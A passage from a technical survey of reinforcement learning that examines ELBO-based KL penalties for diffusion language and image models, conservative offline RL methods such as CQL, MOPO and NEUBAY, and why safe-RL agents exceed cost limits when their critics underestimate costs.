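Jiang and colleagues then applied it to LLaDA, where they mainly report rewards and accuracy, so any change in the slack has to be inferred. Accuracy rose from 12.5% to 75.4% on Countdown with the plain ELBO, and from 25.1% to 97.6% on Sudoku with SPG. Much of the Sudoku gain comes from a weak baseline, since Tang and colleagues obtained 88.2% with SPG at the same text length. Jiang and colleagues also note that results can differ substantially between random seeds.

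Tang and colleagues' *GDSD* paper argues that the ELBO causes two mismatches. The first is the slack in the bound. The second is that the ELBO is based on filling in blanks in random order, while real programs often keep the tokens the model is most confident about and mask the rest again, or work through the text in blocks. If a program always took the first route to AA in the earlier example, it would write AA with probability 0.4, not 0.25. A KL penalty based on random masking can therefore be inaccurate for the texts the model actually produces, even if the bound has no slack.

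Tang and colleagues cite Zhong and colleagues when they say that an inaccurate ELBO can cause training to collapse. But Zhong and colleagues attribute the collapse to noise in the estimated ratio of the current policy's probability for a text to the old copy's. The program estimates the logarithm of this ratio and then takes the exponential, which turns moderate noise into extreme values. Some estimated ratios reached 100,000.

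Clipping does not limit these values when the answer is bad. With a score of −1 and a ratio of 100,000, the formula takes the smaller of −1.2 and −100,000, which is −100,000, so a single noisy estimate dominates the update. The policy then changes a lot, which makes later ratios even more extreme. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, reward collapsed after about 300 steps.

Their solution, StableDRL, clips every ratio and divides the update by the sum of the clipped ratios. It still relies on the ELBO and therefore has slack, but it trained stably for more than 1,000 steps. This is evidence that noise, rather than slack, was the main problem. But training also collapsed when they fixed the ratio at 1, which removes the noise in the ratio but leaves the errors in the ELBO's gradient, so slack could have contributed to that collapse.

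Yu, Xu and colleagues say in *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* that high rewards can amplify inaccurate ELBO-based estimates and destabilise training.

### What accuracy says about the bound

GDSD avoids the likelihood. It takes masked copies of a text and trains the network to raise or lower the log-probability of the missing tokens in proportion to how good the whole text was. To limit drift, it penalises the squared difference between the policy's and the reference policy's predictions for the same masked copy. The network gives these predictions exactly, so there is no gap between estimated and true values to exploit, but the penalty does not measure the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over finished texts.

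Tang and colleagues report a gain of up to 19.6 percentage points over the best ELBO-based method. The largest gain was on Sudoku with Dream-7B, another diffusion model, where accuracy was 71.8% with ESPO and 91.4% with GDSD. About half of that gain came from a separate step that centres the network's log-probabilities, without which GDSD reached 81.3%. On Countdown, GDSD without centring scored 67.5%, barely above ESPO's 66.8%, and centring raised it to 83.5%. With LLaDA, the best version gained between 0.6 and 5 points, depending on the task. Removing the ELBO may help, but these figures are not evidence that its errors usually ruin training.

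ESPO's results are consistent with this. It raised LLaDA's average accuracy from 15.7% to 86.0% on Sudoku and from 18.7% to 81.0% on Countdown, using only two masked copies of each text per estimate. The ESPO paper describes the ELBO as tight in practice, whereas Tang and colleagues call the gap between the ELBO and the true likelihood non-negligible. The ELBO is also used for reinforcement learning at a much larger scale. Tang and colleagues list LLaDA2.1, the successor to a model with 100 billion parameters, as one example.

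High accuracy on Sudoku shows that ELBO-based training can work without collapsing, which would be unlikely if the reward gradient had a large and growing error. But the KL estimate could still be wrong, because a policy can solve more puzzles even if it has drifted further from the reference policy than its penalty indicates.

### Following one route

A program can avoid the ELBO by recording which blanks the model filled at each step and how probable the chosen tokens were, then multiplying these probabilities. *Revolutionizing Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diffusion Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such records in its method, TraceRL. Using them also deals with the mismatch between random masking and the order in which the model fills the blanks.

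However, the result is the probability of one route, not of the text. In the two-token example, a program that took the first route would record 0.4 for AA, although the likelihood is 0.25. *d-TreeRPO* notes that TraceRL does not correct for the other routes. If a fixed rule determines the next position from the partly filled text alone, though, only one route can lead to each text, and its probability is the exact likelihood. Many programs instead let the choice depend on candidate tokens that they then discard, so several routes can lead to the same text.

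Following a route takes a lot of computation. An ELBO estimate may need two or four runs of the network per text, while a route with 128 steps needs up to 128 in each update. TraceRL and d2 merge steps to save time, which loses some accuracy. LLaDOU trains an additional part of the network to choose which blanks to fill. *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (2026) concentrates computation on steps selected using the model's uncertainty, which changes along the route. It also scores intermediate steps by having the model complete the text from there in one go, so that training can reward or punish individual steps.

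### Image diffusion

Image generators usually start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps. With a random sampler, each step draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a normal distribution. The network determines its mean, and the sampler fixes its spread, $\sigma_i$. The likelihood of the final image is again intractable, because infinitely many routes lead to it. But the KL divergence of each step has a simple formula, and adding up the steps gives the KL divergence between the two models' routes:

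$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{routes})=\sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert\mu_{\pi,i}-\mu_{\mathrm{ref},i}\rVert^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right]$$

Here $\mu_{\pi,i}$ and $\mu_{\mathrm{ref},i}$ are the means that the policy and the reference policy use at step $i$, starting from the same partly cleaned image. If the means are 0.02 apart and the spread is 0.1, the step contributes 0.02, and forty such steps contribute 0.8.

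This sum is always at least the KL divergence between the final images. The divergence between routes equals the divergence between the images plus the average divergence between the routes that lead to a given image, which cannot be negative. In the example, the KL divergence between the models' image distributions is therefore at most 0.8. It may be much smaller, or zero if the policy produces the same images by different routes.

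An optimizer can reduce the excess in this estimate, but it cannot push the sum below the true KL divergence. Apart from sampling noise, the estimate gap is therefore always zero or negative. However, training also penalises harmless changes of route. The same inequality holds for text if the route's probability includes the choice of which blanks to fill.

The guarantee applies only to the sampler used in the calculation. Many image generators use a deterministic sampler, which adds no noise between steps. The spread is then zero and the formula no longer works. If developers train with the random sampler and release the model with the deterministic one, the bound on drift does not cover the images the released model produces.

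Such a change is attractive because it saves a lot of time. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Choi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ELBO-based training with FlowGRPO, a method that follows the route from noise to image. The experiments trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, a benchmark that tests whether images match their descriptions. Training with the ELBO and a deterministic sampler reached a score of 0.95 about 4.68 times faster than FlowGRPO. With the ELBO and a random sampler, it was only 1.24 times faster. Most of the gain therefore came from the deterministic sampler, which needs about 10 steps per image instead of 40. ELBO-based training can use that sampler because the ELBO needs only the finished image.

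The results are good evidence that the ELBO works as a training signal. Images also scored well on several quality measures that were not part of the reward. But Choi and colleagues tested six versions of the estimate, and the two that failed to train stably were those with the weighting that makes it a bound on the likelihood. The other four guided training well, but because they weighted the noise levels differently, a KL penalty computed from them has no guaranteed relation to the true KL divergence.

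## Does conservative offline reinforcement learning work when its caution is estimated?

Conservative offline reinforcement learning often works in tests on simulated robots, even though its caution is estimated. But researchers have seen an estimated penalty turn into a bonus, disappear when the rest of the system became accurate, and grow so large that it prevented learning. One common kind of caution seems to work for a different reason than its designers gave.

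### Why a policy drifts to unseen actions

Each record in an offline dataset contains a state $s$, the action $a$ taken there, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. From these the program learns a value function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy $\pi$. A discount factor $\gamma$, often 0.99, makes later rewards count for less. For each record, the program moves its estimate towards a target:

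$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\; r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

If the data do not contain the policy's next action, $\pi(s')$, the program has to guess that action's value. Training favours the highest estimates, so the policy drifts towards unseen actions whose values the program has overestimated. This is the optimizer's curse, and the error persists because an offline program can't try the overvalued action, get a disappointing reward and correct the estimate.

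The error can also compound, because a network that raises one value usually raises similar ones too. Suppose a recorded action's value rises by 1, and the value of the unseen action that follows it then rises by 1.05. The next update raises the recorded action's value by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04. If this repeats for 500 rounds, an error of 1 grows to more than 250 million.

In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) found errors of this size on three datasets from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They tested a common countermeasure, which trains several value networks and uses the lowest estimate. Depending on the dataset, the estimated value of the trained policy was still too high by 3.7 million to 26 trillion with two networks, and by 2,470 to 885,000 with twenty.

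### Lowering the value of unseen actions

Their own method, Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), adds a penalty to the training of the value function:

$$\min_Q\;\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\text{target}\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the dataset and $\alpha$ sets the amount of caution. The first term lowers the values of actions the current policy is likely to take, the second raises the values of recorded actions, and the last keeps values close to their targets. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the last term holds the values of recorded actions in place, so the penalty should mostly lower the values of unseen actions.

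If the program stores a separate value for every state and action, the solution puts each value below its target by

$$\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy, the one that collected the data. Suppose the behaviour policy chose action A 90% of the time and B 10%, while the current policy chooses A 20% of the time and B 80%. With $\alpha=1$, B's value falls by 7 and A's rises by 0.78. The average over the current policy's choices falls by 5.4. CQL can therefore overestimate a single action, but it underestimates the policy as a whole.

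Kumar and colleagues prove that the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value, provided that $\alpha$ is large enough. The required $\alpha$ depends on the amount of data and on how noisy the rewards and transitions are, which a user normally doesn't know. The theorem also assumes that every action has some probability in the data at each recorded state. For an action with no records, the formula above divides by zero. If the values were stored in a table, training would lower that action's value without limit. A neural network also has to fit similar actions, so the size of the penalty depends on how the network generalises. The proofs cover tables, linear functions and some idealised networks, but not the deep networks used in practice.

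A further theorem requires the policy to change slowly, so Kumar and colleagues used a lower learning rate for the policy than for the value function. They adjusted $\alpha$ automatically with a Lagrange multiplier in their robot experiments and fixed it by hand for Atari games. Neither approach computes the value that the theorem requires.

CQL still passed the most relevant test, though the test covers only one robot, the Hopper. CQL is meant to underestimate the value of the policies it trains, and on the three Hopper datasets its estimates were too low by 43, 11 and 7. The test is relevant because it measures errors at the policies that optimization selected, where exploitation would show up.

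### When disagreement becomes a bonus

Another way to estimate caution is to train an ensemble of value networks that start from different random weights. The networks tend to agree where there is data and disagree elsewhere, so a program can subtract the standard deviation of their estimates from the mean.

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) found in *Why So Pessimistic?* that a small design choice can reverse the effect of penalizing disagreement among the networks. A program can train each network towards its own target, or train them all towards one shared target from which it has already subtracted the disagreement. Most earlier methods used a shared target, which seems more cautious because it applies the penalty at every step.

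Penalizing a shared target can raise an estimate, because lowering one value in a network can raise another. Suppose the networks disagree by 1 about action X and by 3 about action Y, and that lowering the target for Y by 1 raises the estimate for X by 0.8, before a discount of 0.5. With a shared target, the penalty of 3 on Y raises the estimate for X by 0.5 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.2. The program then subtracts only 1 for the disagreement about X, so the estimate for X ends up 0.2 higher than it would be with no penalties. With separate targets, each network passes on its own errors, and the program computes the standard deviation at the end. A standard deviation cannot be negative, so subtracting it cannot raise the estimate.

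To check that this can happen, Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated 1,000 small problems with linear value functions. After discarding those whose values would have diverged, they found a bonus for at least one action in 221. Each problem had 25 records with 60 input numbers each, so the rate is weak evidence of how often this happens in realistic datasets. The policy was also fixed, so the simulation shows that the error occurs but not that training exploits it.

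On AntMaze, a set of benchmark tasks in which a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze and is rewarded only at the goal, shared targets failed completely with either 4 or 64 networks. MSG, which uses separate targets, scored above 70 on the largest mazes with 64 networks, compared with 40 to 48 for the best earlier method. The shared-target and separate-target programs differed by two lines of code. It is less clear that bonuses caused the failure, because a shared target that uses the lowest of 64 estimates at every step could also have made the values far too low.

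Even with separate networks, MSG sometimes needed a CQL-style penalty, for example when the data came only from experts. An ensemble trained without examples of bad actions has little basis for predicting how bad they are. Training 64 separate networks also took about nine times as long as training one. Versions that save compute by sharing most of the weights between networks failed on the mazes with most settings.

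Kumar and colleagues reported that CQL scored 54 to 61 on medium mazes and about 15 on large ones, where most earlier methods scored zero. Ghasemipour and colleagues could not reproduce these results despite extensive tuning.

### Subtracting the model's uncertainty

MOPO, a method from 2020, learns a model of the environment from the records and trains the policy on simulated experience from that model. The policy may then move to places where the model's predictions are too favourable. MOPO therefore lowers the predicted reward $\hat r$ wherever the model seems unreliable:

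$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the guarantee behind this penalty:

$$\eta(\pi)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\hat P,\pi}\big[R(s,a)-\gamma\,|G(s,a)|\big]$$

The left side is the policy's return in the real environment. The right side is an average over the states and actions that the policy reaches in the learned model $\hat P$, and $|G|$ measures the effect of the model's error. The bound still holds with a penalty larger than $\gamma|G|$ but may fail with a smaller one. Computing $|G|$ requires knowledge of the real environment, so MOPO uses a heuristic instead. It trains several models that each predict an average next state and a spread around it, and takes the largest spread as $u$. This spread is meant to describe randomness in the environment, not uncertainty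 from limited data.

Lu and colleagues tested how well such heuristics track the model's true error, first on recorded data that the models had not seen. Then they trained policies in the model with no penalty, picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed their actions in the real simulator. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that the penalty ranks all errors correctly and 0 means that it ranks them no better than chance. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner.

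| Penalty | HalfCheetah, unseen data | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, unseen data | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The first two penalties are informative even where policies have exploited the model. They became much less accurate there on HalfCheetah, but not on Hopper. The HalfCheetah result is what one would expect if selection favours places where uncertainty is hard to detect. Lu and colleagues also found that the penalties can be low for data far from the training set, because they track the model's error better than they track distance from the data.

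A high rank correlation doesn't mean the guarantee holds, because a penalty could rank all the errors correctly and still be ten times too small. The test may also be too easy, because these policies exploited the model but weren't trained to avoid the penalty. A policy trained with the penalty would score highest where the predicted reward is too high and the penalty is low, and the correlation could be weaker there.

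### When the model is perfect

If model errors are the main problem, a perfect model should solve it. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and changing nothing else. This removed all uncertainty about the model, so the penalty was zero.

Scores fell by more than 80% on five of nine datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark on which a score of 100 roughly matches expert performance. On all three datasets for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, scores fell from between 88 and 115 to less than 8. Scores for HalfCheetah mostly held up.

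The cause was the short length of the simulations. To stop model errors from building up, these programs usually start from a recorded state and simulate only a few steps. Some states, which Sims and colleagues call edge-of-reach states, are reachable only at the last step. The program uses the value of such a state in the target for the step before, but never updates that value because no simulated action follows the state. These states create the same problem as unseen actions, because the policy learns to head for states whose values are too high and nothing corrects those values.

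The simulated rewards support this explanation. Model errors could have produced the huge estimated values only if these rewards had been around 100 million, but they stayed below 10. Sims and colleagues also built a simple task in which a point moves across a plane, and simulated 10 steps at a time instead of the full 30. The policy improved at first, then began to aim for states it had never visited, and finally ignored the reward. When they supplied correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, a correction that affected 0.4% of states during training, the policy learned the task.

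This is strong evidence of exploitation because the error persisted, training moved the policy towards it, and correcting it in those few places removed the failure.

Sims and colleagues also conclude that penalties like MOPO's work on these benchmarks mainly by preventing errors in the value function, rather than the model errors they were designed for. The penalties can do this because a model tends to be uncertain far from the data, where most edge-of-reach states also lie. This protection disappears as models improve and become less uncertain.

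RAVL, the alternative that Sims and colleagues propose, drops the model penalty and uses the lowest estimate from several value networks. With the true simulator, it scored between 76 and 109 on all nine datasets. RAVL uses shared targets, the design that Ghasemipour and colleagues criticise. But they also found that using the lowest of four estimates worked well on similar robots, though it failed in the mazes, so the flaw does not always matter in practice. Sims and colleagues note that learned models of the robots they tested are already very accurate. Model errors may matter more in other environments.

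### Staying close to an estimated behaviour policy

A program can also penalise the KL divergence between its policy and the behaviour policy, much as RLHF does with the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(r(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\beta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

A small divergence guarantees that the two policies act alike. By a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence in some state is 0.02, the probabilities they give to any set of actions there differ by at most 10 percentage points. But this applies to the true behaviour policy. The records contain actions, not probabilities, so the program has to fit a model of the behaviour policy. For robots this is usually a network that predicts a normal distribution, with a mean $\mu_\beta$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_\beta$ for each state. If the trained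 policy has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log\frac{\sigma_\beta}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_\beta)^2}{2\sigma_\beta^2}-\frac12$$

*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) shows that the fitted standard deviation, $\sigma_\beta$, shrinks towards zero in states far from the data, so the network becomes most certain where it should be least certain. If the trained policy has a standard deviation of 0.1 and its mean is 0.3 away from the fitted one, the divergence is 1.2 when $\sigma_\beta=0.3$ and 497 when $\sigma_\beta=0.01$. The gradient that pulls the policy's mean back is proportional to $1/\sigma_\beta^2$, so it is 900 times as large in the second case.

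This error makes the penalty too large, so the estimate gap is negative and the policy gains nothing by exploiting it. The penalty forces the policy to copy the fitted model's arbitrary guesses in states the experts never visited. In one experiment, when Rudner and colleagues reduced the fitted variance and kept the mean the same, the penalty and its gradients exploded, and training slowed down or failed.

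A lower limit on the variance did not fix this. The penalty stayed finite but still pulled the policy towards bad guesses. In a task where a robot hand opens a door, versions with such a limit succeeded at most 20% of the time. Success rose to nearly 100% when the researchers kept the same mean but took the variance from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from the data. The policies in these experiments could also gather new experience, so the results apply only indirectly to purely offline training, where holding a policy back might do less harm.

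An estimated behaviour policy can also make the penalty too small. Suppose half the drivers in a dataset steered left around an obstacle and half steered right, with steering values centred on −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group. A single normal distribution fitted to both groups has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. A policy that steers straight at the obstacle, also with a standard deviation of 0.1, then has an estimated divergence of 1.8, while the true divergence is about 43. Training could exploit this error if the value function also overestimated the value of driving straight ahead.

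Kumar and colleagues warn that behaviour policies are hard to estimate when data come from several sources. CQL avoids estimating one by using the recorded actions directly. On three datasets that mixed random and expert behaviour, CQL scored between 91 and 111, while BRAC, which keeps the policy close to a fitted behaviour policy, scored between 0 and 30. The gap fits the warning, but nobody measured the error in BRAC's penalty, and the methods differ in other ways.

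### Dropping the penalty

Caution can lead to worse choices even when uncertainty is estimated well. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with two slot machines in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. The data cover only the first machine, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, a program always plays the first machine, even if the second pays out far more often. A program without the penalty can try the second machine a few times and then keep playing whichever is better.

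The NEUBAY method extends this idea to robots, with no penalty for uncertainty. It trains 100 models of the environment and draws one at random for each simulation, so the policy is trained across many possible environments. The policy also has a memory, which lets it adjust its behaviour based on how the real environment responds.

To keep values from exploding, NEUBAY uses long simulations. If a simulation lasts $H$ steps, the target for the first action is

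$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\hat r_{j+1}+\gamma^H Q(s_H,\pi(s_H))$$

The last term of the target is the unreliable guess. If it is too high by 100 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the target is too high by about 95 after 5 steps, but by only about 5 after 300 steps. This follows from the diagnosis by Sims and colleagues, whose analysis Ni and colleagues extend.

NEUBAY scored 80.1 on average on D4RL's robot locomotion datasets, compared with 83.6 for the best conservative method. Across all 33 datasets, it set new records on 7, three of them by a statistically significant margin. It did worse when the data came from a narrow range of behaviour. On AntMaze it scored 28.8, while the best conservative method that learns a model scored 64.9.

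Adding a small penalty to NEUBAY made little difference on average, while a large one lowered the average locomotion score to 57.4. The effect varied widely between datasets, though, and on one Hopper dataset a penalty nearly doubled the score, from 54.2 to 105.8. So explicit caution is not always necessary, but it can still help a great deal.

NEUBAY still relies on estimated uncertainty, because it ends a simulation when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the data. When Ni and colleagues lowered this limit to the level of disagreement that 10% of the data exceed, the average locomotion score fell to 22.5. The simulations were shorter, and the estimated values were again far too high.

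Researchers often choose the amount of caution in published results using information that an offline program would not have. Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real simulator, and say that this is common practice, including for the methods they compare with. A hospital with only patient records could not do this. High benchmark scores therefore show that a suitable level of caution exists, but not that researchers could find it from the data alone.

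### A pessimistic reward model for language

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, apply pessimism to the reward model of a language model. They say their method, PET, makes the KL penalty unnecessary. PET starts with an ordinary reward model $r$ and trains it further:

$$\min_r\;\big[V_r(\pi_r)-V_r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]+\beta\,L_D(r)$$

Here $V_r(\pi)$ is the average reward that $r$ gives to a policy's answers. The policy $\pi_r$ uses best-of-*N* sampling, drawing 64 answers and choosing the one that $r$ scores highest. $L_D$ is the error in predicting human preferences, and $\beta$ weights this error, not a KL penalty. As in CQL, training lowers the scores of answers that optimization would select, relative to ordinary answers, as long as the model still fits the data.

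Xu and colleagues tested PET on summaries of online posts. They trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and had another language model compare the policies' summaries with ones written by people.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against people | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
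| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training with the ordinary reward model produced useless summaries, while training with the pessimistic one produced summaries about as good as those from standard training. In this experiment, pessimism therefore replaced the KL penalty as protection against a bad reward model. It barely improved the win rate, which averaged 41.4% for PET and 40.5% for standard training over two random seeds. When the two were compared directly, PET won 57% of the time.

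The theory does not explain this success. It assumes that the true reward is among those the model can represent, and it covers only best-of-*N* policies. Such a policy stays close to the model it samples from, with a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 for 64 answers. The policy trained with PPO ended with a KL divergence of 114 from the reference policy. The comparison is rough because Xu and colleagues sampled the 64 answers at a higher temperature than the reference policy's, but PPO can clearly reach text that PET never trained the reward model to mark down.

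The claim also rests on small experiments, which used a one-billion-parameter model and two random seeds. The other task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and PET averaged 96.1% on it, compared with 92.0% for standard training. A score for positive tone would miss many other changes that a KL penalty can prevent, such as a loss of fluency or of abilities that the task doesn't use. Training for much longer would be a harder test, since PPO would have more time to find answers that the pessimistic reward model still overrates.

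## Why do reinforcement learning agents break limits that their own estimates say they meet?

A reinforcement learning agent can break a limit that it is estimated to meet because its cost critic predicts too little cost for the actions the policy prefers. Researchers have measured such underestimates in several standard methods, and more cautious estimates usually reduce the violations. But a critic may also predict too little cost because its training data contain too few accidents, and the published experiments do not clearly separate this cause from the policy exploiting the critic's errors.

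### The training loop

Wu and colleagues study SAC-Lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to Soft Actor-Critic, a standard learning method. The agent acts in its environment and stores a record of each step, including the step's cost $c$. The program repeatedly draws a batch of these records and makes three updates.

It first changes the policy to raise the predicted reward minus $\lambda$ times the predicted cost. Then it refits the cost critic $\widehat{Q}_c$, moving each prediction towards the target

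$$c+\gamma\,\widehat{Q}_c(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that the current policy would take there. Finally it adjusts the multiplier, with step size $\eta$ and cost limit $d$:

$$\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\max\big\{0,\;\lambda+\eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\widehat{Q}_c]-d\big)\big\}$$

The only observed cost in this loop is $c$, which covers a single step. The rest of the target comes from the critic's own predictions, which also determine whether the multiplier rises or falls.

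### How one low estimate spreads

Suppose a delivery robot has a cost limit of 2 and can take a wide route or a shortcut. Its critic estimates the cost of the wide route correctly but predicts only half the true cost of the shortcut.

| Route | Reward | True cost | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Shortcut | 8 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

With the true costs, the wide route would score higher once $\lambda$ exceeded 1.67. With the estimated costs, the shortcut scores higher by $2+0.3\lambda$, so raising the multiplier would only increase its lead. Because the estimated cost is below the limit, the multiplier instead falls to zero, and the robot keeps taking a route whose true cost is 50% above the limit.

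The error also spreads to earlier steps, because the target for the step before the shortcut includes the low prediction. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 1.5 at the shortcut becomes 1.49 one step earlier and 1.36 ten steps earlier, so the states that lead to the shortcut look safe too. If the policy's preference for low estimates also makes each target a further 0.01 too low, these new errors can add up to 0.01/(1 − 0.99), or 1.

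Unlike an offline program, this robot can correct its mistake by driving the shortcut, recording the true costs and refitting the critic. If the critic keeps underestimating costs, the policy may be finding new errors as fast as the data correct the old ones, or costs may be so rare that the correction takes a long time.

### Why errors in cost matter more than errors in reward

A reward estimate only has to rank actions correctly, but the training algorithm also compares the cost estimate with a limit, so its value matters as well. Wu and colleagues point out that, for a given policy, the best multiplier is infinite if the estimated cost is above the limit and zero if it is below. When the cost is close to the limit, a tiny error can therefore push the multiplier in the wrong direction. Training tends to bring the cost close to the limit, because policies that use all the cost they are allowed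 usually earn more reward.

The numbers that the program compares can also be small. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, give the usual formula for converting a limit on the cost of an episode of $T$ steps into a limit on the critic's discounted prediction:

$$d=d_{\text{episode}}\;\frac{1-\gamma^T}{T(1-\gamma)}$$

If costs are spread evenly over an episode, a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps is equivalent to a discounted limit of 2.5 at a discount factor of 0.99. If the critic underestimates the discounted cost by 1, a policy that appears to be exactly at the limit has a true discounted cost of 3.5, or about 35 per episode.

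*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) calls bias "doubly important" when the critic both guides the policy and sets the multiplier. In the experiments, this bias prevented the agents from learning safe policies, and standard corrections did not help. The researchers then set the multiplier from the cost measured in each training episode, which worked if the multiplier changed slowly enough. In the robot example, using the measured cost would make $\lambda$ rise as it should. However, the robot would still take the shortcut until the critic learned the shortcut's true cost, because its estimated cost is lower.

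### What researchers have measured

Wu and colleagues tested SAC-Lag on two simulated robot tasks. At various points in training they ran the current policy for 100 episodes, averaged the discounted cost and compared it with the critic's prediction. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policies often broke the limit.

Old data may make SAC-Lag's error worse, but it is not the only cause of such errors. SAC-Lag is an off-policy method, meaning that it learns from records that earlier versions of the policy collected, and these may not reflect what the current policy does. Gao and colleagues also found consistent underestimates in two on-policy methods, which learn only from the current policy's experience: CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization), which keeps each new policy close to the last one, and PID Lagrangian, which changes how the multiplier moves. The true costs in this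 comparison were averages over 1,000 episodes, so sampling error should be small.

Gao and colleagues conclude that underestimated costs explain the frequent violations in such methods, but their measurements only partly support this. On-policy methods usually compare the limit with the measured cost of recent episodes, so a low cost prediction from the critic does not necessarily distort the multiplier. It can still distort the policy, but only if the critic underestimates the cost of some actions more than others, and an average error does not show whether it does.

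Violations can also occur when the critic is accurate. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace many of them to the multiplier. An ordinary multiplier adds up past violations, so it reacts late. By the time it brings the cost down, it is often too high, and the cost falls well below the limit. The multiplier then drops too far, and the cost exceeds the limit again. PID Lagrangian dampens these swings by also responding to the size of the current violation and to how fast the cost is rising. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) continues this work with a controller that estimates and offsets disturbances.

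During such a swing, the estimates may correctly show that the agent is over the limit. The underestimates are a separate problem. Gao and colleagues also found them in PID Lagrangian, so a steadier multiplier does not remove them.

### Adding a margin for disagreement

Wu and colleagues train four to six cost critics from different random starting weights. They use an upper confidence bound instead of a single prediction, calculated as the mean of the predictions plus $k$ standard deviations. Suppose four critics predict costs of 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.2, and the limit is 2. The mean is 1.6 and the standard deviation is 0.45. The bound is within the limit at 1.82 when $k=0.5$, but exceeds it at 2.49 when $k=2$.

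Without the margin ($k=0$), the agent committed many more violations, and on two tasks where robots press buttons, training never settled on a policy within the limit. A larger $k$ generally lowered the cost but could also lower the reward, because the agent then avoided safe but unfamiliar actions.

The bound protects only against errors that differ between critics. Each critic learns from its own predictions, which helps keep their errors separate, but they all learn from the same records. On one of the button tasks, the bound did not exceed the true cost early in training, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the rarity of costs. If the records contain almost no collisions, every critic can predict a cost near zero, and the standard deviation of their predictions is then near zero too.

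*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest of four predictions when deciding whether to block an action, so a dangerous action looks safe only if all four are too low.

Wu and colleagues combine their bound with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty for estimated costs near or above the limit. In the policy's update, this replaces $\lambda$ with

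$$\tilde\lambda=\max\big\{0,\;\lambda+\kappa\,(\widehat{C}-d)\big\}$$

where $\widehat{C}$ is the estimated cost and $\kappa$ is a constant, usually 10. An estimate 0.3 above the limit immediately raises the weight by 3, and one 0.3 below lowers it by 3. Without this term, performance swung severely. With it, the policy changes less, so the agent collects more data about the behaviour it is settling on. The critics then agree more and the margin shrinks.

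This faster response makes an accurate estimate even more important. If the estimate is 1 too low, the weight on cost can immediately be 10 too low. The confidence bound and the augmented Lagrangian therefore work best together, and Wu and colleagues call the combination CAL.

CAL also ran on a real advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers. It bid for advertising slots, had to meet each advertiser's target for return on spending, and could update its policy only once a week. In the fourth week, CAL still violated 17.3% of the targets, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods. It also brought in more than twice as much in payments as any of them, so a cautious method does not always earn less reward.

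### Remembering unsafe states

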